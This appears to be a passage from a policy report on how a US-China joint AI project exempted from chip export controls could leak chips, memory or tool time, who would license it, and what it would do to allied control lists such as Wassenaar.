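IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Suppose a project under exemption B received that many in a year. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it calculates at the same speed. Nvidia's newer B200, which the US does not allow into China, counts as about 2.5, judging by Epoch's figures. The table compares possible leaks with Epoch's central estimate of 480,000 for smuggling in 2025 alone.

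| Share diverted | One million H200s | Compared with 2025 smuggling | One million B200s | Compared with 2025 smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2% | 25,000 | 5% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 10% | 125,000 | 26% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 21% | 250,000 | 52% |
| 20% | 200,000 | 42% | 500,000 | 104% |

The project would have to lose almost half of its H200s, or about a fifth of its B200s, to match what smugglers probably brought in in 2025. If the true figure was 189,000, the bottom of Epoch's range, a 5% leak of H200s would equal about a quarter of it.

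A leak could therefore be small compared with existing smuggling and still be a scandal. An inspector could account for 99% of a million chips and still miss the diversion of 10,000, which would be one of the largest on record and about the size of the whole Aperia case.

A project might also reduce smuggling. When Washington lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first, according to Epoch. But that decision allowed ordinary sales, whereas a project might reserve its chips for its own work. Chinese labs outside the project would then want smuggled chips as much as before.

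A Chinese lab could also misuse the project's chips without removing them. If its staff ran their own training jobs on 5% of the project's computing time, the lab would gain as much as if it had taken 5% of the chips. This is the main risk under exemption A, although the data centre would be outside China and the host government could supervise it.

### Memory is easier to hoard

Counting a project's H200s also accounts for the memory inside them. Under Exemption C, however, HBM stacks would go to China separately, and they are small enough for a buyer to store until it has processors to put them in. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected an American ban, which came that December.

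Packaging losses would make it hard to know how much memory the project needed. Suppose it needs 500,000 processors with six stacks each, or three million working stacks. If packaging spoils 10% of the stacks ordered, the project has to order about 3.33 million. If the packaging plant reports losses of 20%, the project can order 3.75 million. The extra 417,000 or so stacks would be enough for another 62,500 processors, even after the real losses. South Korean suppliers could limit this by requiring the plant to return each failed stack before they replaced it.

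### A machine can stay in place and still leak

An immersion lithography machine is about the size of a bus, and ASML's own engineers install and service it, so ASML would soon notice if one disappeared. The harder problem is that the same machine can make both permitted and forbidden chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, offers processes ranging from 350 nanometres, a 1990s technology, to 7 nanometres, which is good enough for AI processors.

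A small share of one machine's time could produce many processors. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the machine makes 5,000 exposures a day and an advanced wafer needs 50, so it can process 100 wafers a day. If the fab gave a tenth of that time to another customer, it could process 10 wafers a day for that customer, or 3,650 a year. At 30 good processors per wafer, that is about 110,000 processors a year. The fab's other machines would need spare time too.

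Those processors would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so strict accounting for HBM would limit what China could gain by using the lithography machines to make extra processors. If the project received only enough HBM stacks for its own chips, the extra processors would be of little use for advanced AI until China could make or smuggle enough HBM.

#### Applied Materials and SMIC

The best-documented case involving tools concerns ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In early 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials admitted 56 violations of export rules involving $126 million worth of implanters for SMIC. The account below comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*.

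SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, mostly without needing a licence. In September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials that it now needed a licence for many sales to SMIC, and that December BIS extended the requirement to everything under American export law. Applied Materials applied for licences, but it also moved some assembly and testing of SMIC's implanters from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary. Nearly all the parts still came from the United States. The company's trade staff believed that the work in South Korea made the equipment foreign, so that American law no longer applied, but they had taken that test from customs law, and it does not appear in the export rules.

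The company made 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two others. Throughout this period it also did lawful business with SMIC. It requested hundreds of licences, shipped goods it thought were outside American control, and supplied SMIC affiliates that were not on the restricted list. SMIC was the named customer from the start, so nobody needed to hide a machine. The company misjudged which shipments needed a licence, and a project exemption would add more rules about which shipments need one.

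Applied Materials was in a hurry largely because of foreign competition. It expected to lose $112–150 million a year if SMIC bought implanters elsewhere, and one manager warned that SMIC had competitors "knocking on their door". The company paid a $252 million penalty, which BIS describes as the legal maximum and which equals roughly two years of the implanter sales it had feared losing. It must also audit its compliance twice, and could lose its export privileges for three years if it fails to pay or to complete the audits. SMIC has been able to use the machines since 2021 and 2022.

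#### What Congress found about lawful sales

Far more tools reach China legally. In October 2025 the House select committee on competition with China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from five leading toolmakers, including ASML and Tokyo Electron. This was 66% more than in 2022, when the main American controls began. The committee blamed differences between the American, Dutch and Japanese rules, which let non-American toolmakers supply some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not.

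Together, the implanters in the Applied Materials case were worth about a third of 1% of that year's sales. A violation of this size is already easy to overlook, and Exemption C would add more lawful machines to the trade, along with continuing shipments of parts and visits by engineers.

### Would tracking and inspection work?

The proposed Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Faisal. Nvidia already has software called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American auditors. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The software covers just over 100,000 processors so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

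One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal from a trusted server and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the signal was sent, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that in practice the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

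That is good enough to detect that a chip licensed for Malaysia is in Shanghai. It would be much less useful for exemption B, because a project site in Beijing might have several other data centres within 20 miles. It also can't show who is using a chip. Voltgrid News adds that Fleet Intelligence relies on chips signing reports about themselves, which only Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips support. The H200 belongs to an older family, so a project that used H200s would need another method. A well-resourced adversary might also be able to fake a chip's location.

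Nvidia is checking its customers more closely too. It has cut its list of approved buyers in Asia by more than half, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia also asks companies that rent out its chips to name their own customers before it allocates chips to them. These checks help expose shell companies, but they would add little at a project site, where everybody already knows who the customer is.

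#### Counting chips in person

Inspectors could do much better if China let them in. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry in which every advanced chip has a unique number, with records of each change of hands and random audits. The audits need not be large. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and inspectors look for n chips chosen at random from the registry, then

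probability of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors who look for 300 chips have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone, even if the project has a million chips. If 0.1% are missing, they would need to look for about 3,000 to have the same chance. Either search is manageable, provided that the inspectors choose the chips themselves, can reach them before anyone has time to bring missing ones back, and can tell a genuine chip from a relabelled one.

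Inspectors would have to return repeatedly at short notice, because a single visit is not enough to prevent diversion. Epoch's list of diverted chips includes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. China might refuse such inspections, as it did in the 1970s when the United States wanted to inspect a single computer used for oil surveys. They would be easier for China to accept in a project it helped to run, especially if Chinese inspectors had the same rights at sites in other countries.

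Inspectors would also need to know what the project was using its chips for. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips that the project has reported as idle. A late or missing response could be a sign of undeclared work, but a forbidden training run hidden among permitted ones would be harder to recognise.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter controls in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and initially give inspectors continuous physical access. It is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas a joint project would be building frontier AI. But it would prevent lawful chips from being used to hide unlawful ones,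 since any cluster above the limit outside a monitored site would be a violation, wherever its chips came from. China would have to reveal all its large clusters, including those with smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information.

None of these methods would work as well for tools. Inspectors could easily count lithography machines, but they would also have to check which wafers went through them, and a fab's production records contain its most valuable secrets. Know-how is even harder to monitor. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the transfer of memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT. South Korea has strict laws on such technology and strong reasons to enforce them, but it caught the leak only after it had happened.

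### What a leak would do to the allies

A leak would probably do more political than practical damage. Epoch's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Diverting 50,000 H200s from a project would add about 2.5% to that total and hardly change what the Dutch and Japanese tool controls achieve. But a Dutch minister would have to explain why ASML must keep refusing Chinese orders while American chips sent to China under an exemption were reaching the companies the controls were meant to hold back.

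The consequences of a leak would depend largely on whose goods had leaked. If American chips went missing, allied companies' sacrifice would look foolish. If a Dutch machine were found making chips for a military supplier, the Dutch government would be embarrassed, and parliament might well demand tighter licensing. Tighter licensing would help the controls but hurt the project, which would still need Dutch parts to keep its machines running.

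If a chip went missing, the members would also argue over who was responsible. Washington would have licensed it, a Taiwanese company would have made it with South Korean memory, and the project would have been guarding it in China. Responsibility was complicated even in the simpler Applied Materials case, where an American company sent American equipment through South Korea and used a South Korean contractor for some of the labour. The order in that case concerns only American law, but the shipments left from an ally's territory.

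Such disputes could last for years. Applied Materials made its last illegal shipment to SMIC in June 2022 and settled in 2026. Until the facts were public, allied governments would have to respond to suspicions they could not check. For example, Howard Lutnick suggested that an EUV machine was operating in China and ASML denied it, but the exchange did little to settle the question.

Allies would also worry about being punished for another country's leak. The November 2026 rule that extended licence requirements to Malaysia and four other countries has already drawn this complaint. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an American server supplier with a base in Malaysia who supports more safeguards but fears "vilifying an entire region", since customers who have passed every check now face another. Congress is also unlikely to draw fine distinctions.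 Senator Tim Scott said at Jensen Huang's hearing that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

An ally that expects this kind of response has a reason to keep quiet, so Washington will probably hear less from the countries that goods pass through if it treats them more harshly. If Japanese officials noticed that a project fab was ordering more spare parts than its machines could use, telling Washington might stop a diversion, but it might also lead to new American restrictions on Japanese toolmakers.

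## Who would license the exemption, and what would that do to shared control lists?

Companies would receive a project exemption as a series of licences, and no single government could issue all of them. Washington and Beijing would decide whether an AI server could go to a project site in China. Repairing a Dutch machine there would also need permission from The Hague. None of these licences would breach the allies' shared control lists, because the lists determine which goods need a licence and each government decides who gets one. An exemption could still gradually weaken the lists through the way officials use them.

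### The path of one server

Suppose a server maker wants to send a machine with eight H200s to a project site near Shanghai under exemption B. TSMC made the processors in Taiwan, SK Hynix supplied the memory, and Nvidia brought the chips to the United States, as the January 2026 rule requires. The server maker then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence.

The Bureau has nine days to pass the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce Department official, makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members, and finally to the president. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, but the count can pause while officials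 wait for information from the applicant.

The table shows who could approve, delay or refuse the server, and who could do the same for a visit to service an ASML machine at a project fab under exemption C.

| Authority | The server | The service visit |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Grants or refuses the licence | Licenses American parts and the work of American staff |
| US Departments of State, Defense and Energy | Can object and appeal | Can object and appeal |
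| US Congress | No formal role yet; the AI Overwatch Act would add one | No formal role yet; the MATCH Act would tighten the rules |
| The Hague | None | Licenses controlled parts, software and technology |
| Tokyo | Only if the server leaves from Japan | Only for controlled parts sent from Japan |
| Seoul | None over the finished server | Only for controlled parts or know-how sent from South Korea |
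| Beijing | Licenses the import; can discourage the purchase | Visas, customs clearance and rules on taking data abroad |

The Dutch government has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so it cannot control a chip just because an ASML machine printed it. South Korea's influence ends when the memory leaves for Taiwan. Seoul could gain a say by requiring SK Hynix to get permission before supplying memory for the project, but SK Hynix would often not know which chips were going to the project.

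The Chinese government would belong to the project and also clear its imports, so officials who wanted to protect domestic chipmakers could slow deliveries even if their colleagues wanted the project to succeed.

The exporter can also refuse, since a licence allows a sale but doesn't require it. When Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, it also introduced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

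### American disputes over H200 licences

President Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, but almost two months later the State Department was holding up exports for a national security review, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The Commerce Department had already cleared the exports, but other parts of the government wanted tighter controls, as btw.media notes. Chinese companies held back their orders until they knew whether they would get licences and on what conditions.

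By autumn, critics were complaining that the government had approved sales too readily. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, had been pressing staff to approve them faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The dispute then reached Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Members of Congress criticised the administration for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, and senior White House officials discussed removing Lutnick, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). In December the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on the 17th (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

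The accounts of the State Department's delay and Kessler's haste both come from unnamed people, and they don't establish whether the reviews were too strict or too lax. A Dutch official relying on an American finding that a project site was safe would still want to know whether it came from a full review or one rushed on orders.

### What the AI Overwatch Act would do to exemption B

The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on AI chip exports into law and give Congress a role in licensing those exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one version 42 to 2 in January 2026. Republican senator Jim Banks and five colleagues from both parties introduced another in April, and a third became part of the Senate's defence bill in July. None had become law as of 8 December.

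The April version of the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) defines "covered" data-centre chips to include those with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, such as the H200, and those with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H20 falls just short of the processing limits, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it would probably be covered.

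"Restricted" chips are those that score 21,000 or more, which include Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and any first marketed after 1 January 2026 that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia therefore could not design a new chip for the project that qualified by scoring just under 21,000.

#### The 18-month bar

The April bill would make the Commerce Department refuse every licence to send restricted chips to China, with no time limit and no waiver. The defence-bill version limits the ban to 18 months, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. An earlier draft set two years, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on the senator's website.

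If the president signed that version on 31 December 2026 and the ban began immediately, it would last until the end of June 2028. Until then, sites in China could receive only H200s or other older chips under exemption B. One B200, a Blackwell chip, does the work of about 2.5 H200s, so the project would need about a million H200s to match 400,000 B200s. The project would also need more electricity, and inspectors would have more chips to track.

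Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, defends the lack of an emergency waiver, arguing that no plausible scenario would require urgent exports of advanced chips to China. A joint project would not be such an emergency, but it does fit Khawam's broader objection that a fixed ban can outlast the reasoning behind it. Khawam would prefer Congress to review individual sales of the best chips as well.

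#### The 30-day review

The government would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence for covered chips. The House version would let Congress use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The April Senate bill requires the same notice but contains no special procedure for blocking a licence. According to Faisal, the defence-bill version gives Congress a 30-day window to block one.

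The House sponsors copied this arrangement from American arms sales. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales and none has blocked a sale, because the president can veto a resolution and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A president who wanted exemption B could probably get the H200 licences through.

Congress has more influence over arms sales before the formal notice. The State Department usually shows a proposed sale to the committees 20 to 40 days earlier, and generally waits if a senior member objects. The practice works because both sides find it useful, and Khawam doubts that such a habit would develop under an administration that dislikes the law. A joint project might change that, since its sponsors would need Congress for money and for any exception to the 18-month bar.

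The wait would also be longer in summer, because the April bill extends the 30 days to 60 if the notice arrives between 10 July and 7 September. If the server maker applied on 1 June 2027 and the departments took their full 90 days, Congress would receive the notice on 30 August and the licence could follow on 29 October. Beijing's import licence might take even longer.

#### What officials would have to certify

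The April bill forbids a general licence, and Banks's summary of the defence-bill version also rules out blanket approvals. The project could therefore not obtain one decision that covered all its future chips. For each licence, the April bill would require the Commerce Department to certify, among other things, that:

- there are enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities
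- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to American buyers
- the sale will not harm the American lead over China in installed computing power

The condition on military and intelligence support would be the hardest to meet honestly. Chinese law obliges companies to help state security bodies, and the bill requires officials to explain how a licence deals with such laws. Officials would struggle to give that explanation if China's government were a member of the project. The condition on computing power would become harder to meet as the project grew.

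Banks's summary of the defence-bill version lists narrower certifications on American supply, the world's chipmaking capacity, existing rules on users and uses, and unauthorised remote access. A large order for the project could fail the capacity test, because TSMC would have to make those chips instead of others.

The April bill would also cancel existing licences for covered chips and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China. A president would find it difficult to present that strategy and propose a joint project with China in the same year.

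The bill could still fail. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for chips, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, Khawam reports. The smuggling scandal has since improved the prospects for new controls. In November House Speaker Mike Johnson said he saw "a developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters.

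A law could be better than a presidential decision for the allies. If Congress passed an exception for the project with stated limits, allied governments could read it and expect it to last longer than the H20 and H200 policies did. But few members who voted for the AI Overwatch Act would be eager to write such an exception.

### A service visit to a Dutch machine

Suppose an immersion DUV machine at the project's fab breaks down and needs a new light-source module. ASML applies to the Dutch customs office that handles export licences, and the foreign ministry decides sensitive cases. If the module comes from San Diego, ASML may also need an American licence. An American citizen on the repair team may need another, even if every part is Dutch. The team then needs Chinese visas, and Chinese officials could object to the engineers taking the machine's data home for analysis.

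The visit can fail even if each approval is likely. If four offices each approved nine visits in ten, and their decisions were independent, only about 66% of visits would go ahead (0.9⁴). In practice officials watch one another, so one government's approval would make the next more likely, and one refusal might lead to others.

A "large project authorisation" under EU law might help. It lets one exporter supply a type of goods to named users for a specified large project, usually for up to four years. The Dutch government could use one to approve parts for the newer immersion machines in advance, and attach reporting conditions. It would need a similar arrangement under its own order for the older machines, which are on the Dutch national list. The American licences would remain separate.

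#### When The Hague withdrew a licence

The Dutch government can also revoke a licence before delivery. It had licensed ASML to keep shipping some newly restricted machines until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers.

Bloomberg reported at the time that American officials had asked ASML to cancel some of these shipments. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had first called the Dutch government, which suggested that the Americans speak to ASML. If the report is right, American persuasion partly led to a decision that was formally Dutch. The same could happen in a joint project, so Chinese members would have reason to doubt any delivery date until the machine arrived.

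#### When licensing moved to The Hague

When the Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i from Washington in September 2024, more sales needed a licence than before. The American requirement had covered only sales to certain advanced Chinese fabs, whereas the Dutch one covered sales to any buyer outside the EU.

In this rare case, an ally gained authority without weakening the shared controls. The change also made the Dutch government responsible for any refusal. In August 2024, Bloomberg had reported that the government would probably let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China expire at the end of the year. Prime Minister Dick Schoof responded that the government would also consider ASML's economic interests. Dutch ministers could avoid choosing between refusing a licence and protecting those interests as long as Washington made the decision.

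A project exemption could move authority in the same way. If Washington waived its licences for the project's machines, the Dutch government would make the final decision on each one, and Beijing and ASML could focus their lobbying on it.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

Even if every chip and machine arrived, governments could stop the project from moving the models it produced. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to placing restricted models on computers abroad, but not to letting foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future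 of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

Under exemption A, the draft might require a Chinese lab to get a licence before bringing its own model or training methods to a data centre in Geneva. Under exemptions B and C, it could require one before other members received a copy of a model trained at a Chinese site. China could instead let foreign scientists query the model over the internet while keeping it in China. That would be enough for some safety tests, but it would not let the other members examine the model's internal workings or run it if relations broke down.

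Washington has a similar power over American models, though its scope is unclear. The Trump administration has not published its framework for licensing AI models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments as an unknown. A joint project would therefore need permission for its results as well as its equipment. Unless the members settled this at the start, one of them could hold the finished model and require the others to apply for a licence to obtain it.

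### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

Most of the licences for machines depend on control lists, and the widest shared list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 as the successor to CoCom. Its 42 members include the United States, the three allies and Russia, but not China. It maintains one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

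Technical experts discuss proposed changes to the Wassenaar lists during the year, and the members decide on them in Vienna, usually in December. Every member has to agree. Each then puts the changes into its own law and decides its own licences. In CoCom, one government could block another's sale of a listed item, but Wassenaar members have no such power. They tell one another about certain refusals. If one member has refused a sale of a sensitive item in the past three years, another may still approve an essentially identical sale, but is supposed to report it.

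The consensus rule became a serious obstacle after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A new entry on the list usually makes a technology harder for Russia to obtain, and Russia can block it by withholding agreement. The members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many proposals Russia has blocked and how many would have failed anyway. The list still changes in small ways, but Western governments have had to put many of their proposals on chips and quantum computers into national law instead.

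The most important shared restriction on immersion lithography machines never depended on the Wassenaar list, because one number in the list's formula excludes a typical machine. Both the list and the Dutch order of 2023 cover lithography machines that print features of 45 nanometres or less, but the list multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and the Dutch order by 0.25. A typical immersion machine therefore comes out at about 50 nanometres (0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35) under Wassenaar, too large to be controlled, but at 36 under the Dutch order, which controls it. EUV machines are on the Wassenaar list because their wavelength is much shorter.

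### Lists agreed without Russia

Governments filled the gap with plurilateral controls, which are matching national rules adopted by a few like-minded states. Spain introduced controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking technology in 2023. France and Britain followed with similar controls in early 2024, as did Canada and Japan later that year. The United States published its own version in September 2024. Exporters could send many of the items without an individual American licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other countries an incentive to join.

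The EU's November 2025 update went further by making some of these entries binding on all 27 member states, so a buyer could no longer get the same goods from another EU country without a licence. EU law already let member states apply one another's national controls in some cases, but the common list made this automatic.

Plurilateral controls are faster to adopt because Russia has no vote on them, but they are also easier to leave. Removing an item from the Wassenaar list requires the same unanimity as adding one, so a single member can keep EUV machines on the list. Japan, however, can delete an entry from its national list without anyone else's consent, and no secretariat keeps an agreed text that other governments could compare the change with.

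### How a standing exemption could wear the lists down

An exemption that lasted for years would first attract requests for equal treatment. Gulf states that want American chips could ask why their projects deserve closer scrutiny than China's. A Japanese toolmaker could ask METI for the same terms as a Dutch competitor. Washington had to defend similar special treatment after the nuclear waiver for India. In this case, the favoured country would be the main target of the controls, so almost any other applicant could claim to be less dangerous.

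New items might also go unlisted. A government that proposes a new entry has to explain why the item is dangerous and who might misuse it. American officials would find this awkward if the project's Chinese fab had just ordered the item, and Japanese officials might not bother to propose an entry if they expected Washington to waive the control.

Suppose the lists cover every important tool today, new kinds of tool replace a tenth of the important ones each year, and nobody adds the new ones. After five years the lists would cover 59% of the important tools (0.9⁵). These numbers are invented, and real lists would probably lose coverage more slowly, because many entries set a performance limit and so automatically cover better versions of the same machine. But a new method of joining memory layers may need a new entry.

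Looser licensing would be the hardest change to notice. Once an official has approved a deposition tool for the project without scandal, the completed file and its conditions make it easier to approve the same tool for another Chinese fab. The Wassenaar reporting system would do little to reveal this, since many of the tools are not on its list and a project licence could resemble the undercutting that the system exists to expose. Published figures would not reveal it either. Reuters reported in January 2025 that the Dutch government left most of ASML's sales out of its data on dual-use exports.

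#### Why the lists might survive

One argument against this worry is that the lists impose few obligations. Wassenaar has no treaty and no penalties, and its dual-use list covers goods whatever their destination. A Dutch licence for a machine at a project fab would comply with it, as thousands of licences for other listed goods do each year. Governments that want to sell to China more freely can already do so, and the Dutch and Japanese restrictions have lasted because those governments chose to keep them.

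Earlier control regimes also kept operating after they granted exceptions. CoCom approved more than a thousand exceptions in some years, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group continued to tighten its rules after making an exception for India. More recently, the EU and Japan updated their control lists while Washington was easing its restrictions on chip sales, though officials had prepared some of the changes in advance.

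These arguments are convincing about the text of the lists but weaker on licensing. CoCom's members had to bring exceptions to the committee, where the others could see them and object, but the three allies and Washington have no such committee for chipmaking tools. If METI approved 40 deposition tools for Chinese fabs outside the project in one year and 90 the next, the lists could stay the same, and the Dutch government might learn of the increase from Tokyo Electron's accounts.

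## Could a project be arranged so that allies keep their controls?

The allies could probably keep their controls if the project received finished chips and not the machines that make them. The three allies would also need a say before Washington granted the exemption, and a way to see one another's licences afterwards. Published designs for international AI projects contain parts of such an arrangement. But these designs were mostly meant to prevent disaster or stop one country from controlling very powerful AI, so they include little about keeping allied export controls in place.

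### What the published designs would do to allied controls

An early design gave China one of the largest roles. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The United States and China could both champion it, and it might be in Singapore, which has strong relations with both. Members would restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment only to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. If China joined and complied, these restrictions would no longer apply to it, and the Dutch government would need another reason to refuse it an EUV machine. The paper does not address whether the plan was politically feasible.

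Belfield calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", because frontier AI has military uses and a partner could steal the models. Belfield prefers a project run by the United States with its allies and their companies, backed by a treaty similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import large numbers of advanced AI chips only if an international agency had verified that they followed its safety rules, and China could in principle qualify.

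A rule like this would give allied ministers a reason for their decisions that did not depend on Washington's latest policy. However, it is based on how safely a country develops AI, whereas the Dutch licensing criteria concern weapons, dependence and technological lead. China could therefore pass the safety test and still be the country those criteria are meant to restrain.

#### Founding members with votes

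William MacAskill, a philosopher, would give the allies considerable formal power. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has nine founding members. Five already share intelligence with one another: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply chain. China could join later and buy a voting share. MacAskill warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong and offers them for criticism.

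The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need one more founder, such as Germany, to do so.

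This veto might not help allies block China's entry. The draft's list of major decisions includes whether to exclude a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules. Read literally, the draft would require allies who disliked China's terms of entry to win a two-thirds majority to keep it out. The list does not include export licences.

China would also gain more from membership than from exemption B. The project's own data centres would all be in founding countries, half of them in the United States, but every member could buy frontier chips for itself. Members would need the project's approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Even the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November would take about 39 days to reach that limit at half their rated speed. China could therefore do a great deal with imported chips without the project's approval.

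MacAskill also lists threats that chip-supplying countries could make to get the United States to share control, such as refusing to supply it with EUV machines or supplying China instead. Supplying China would itself break the allied controls. A vote in the project would give these countries a less damaging way to press their case.

#### Easier rules for chips than for tools

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement to halt work towards superintelligence has the most carefully reasoned rule on chip supply. Members could normally sell one another AI chips, with tracking, but sales of chipmaking tools would carry no presumption of approval. They reason that chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. A country that withdrew would have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking tools.

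An Executive Council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking tools by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The Dutch government could still refuse ASML a licence under its own law, but it would have no vote in the Council. The rule would also cover sales between other signatories, so China could veto the sale of an ASML machine to Samsung. The Council could admit more members, and the Netherlands would have good reason to insist on a seat before signing.

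OpenAI has supported a more modest idea, a US-led global body for AI governance with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A body that only set standards and coordinated oversight would need no exemption from the controls on chips or tools.

### Asking the allies before granting the exemption

Allied governments would have little reason to defend the remaining controls if they learned of an exemption only after Washington and Beijing had agreed on it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the first American controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the technology contest against their will, and that both still resist some of what Washington asks. The space station's partners accepted Russia after Washington had settled the main terms, but they were not giving up any sales for the station.

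Washington could make its waiver take effect only after all three allies had accepted its terms in writing and named the controls they would keep for everyone else. Allied ministers would then have an agreement they had helped to write and could defend in parliament.

The United States would have to spend time and make concessions to get this consent. The Dutch government would probably ask for relief from the MATCH Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. French President Emmanuel Macron, speaking beside Jetten, called for European solidarity with any member state under economic pressure.

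A government whose consent is required can also refuse it or keep demanding more in return, and Beijing would know which three governments to lobby. Belfield worries that formal voting would lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, and expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could always leave. But some could leave more easily than others. Belfield points out that East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, so Japan and South Korea might agree to an exemption they thought was a mistake.

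Delay would be especially harmful to an AI project. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that ITER, a fusion project that rival powers fund together, is nine years behind schedule. An AI project that took even two years to agree on its next order of chips would probably no longer be at the frontier. The allies could limit the delay by voting once on the scope of the exemption and letting routine orders within it go ahead without a vote.

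### A joint committee on exceptions

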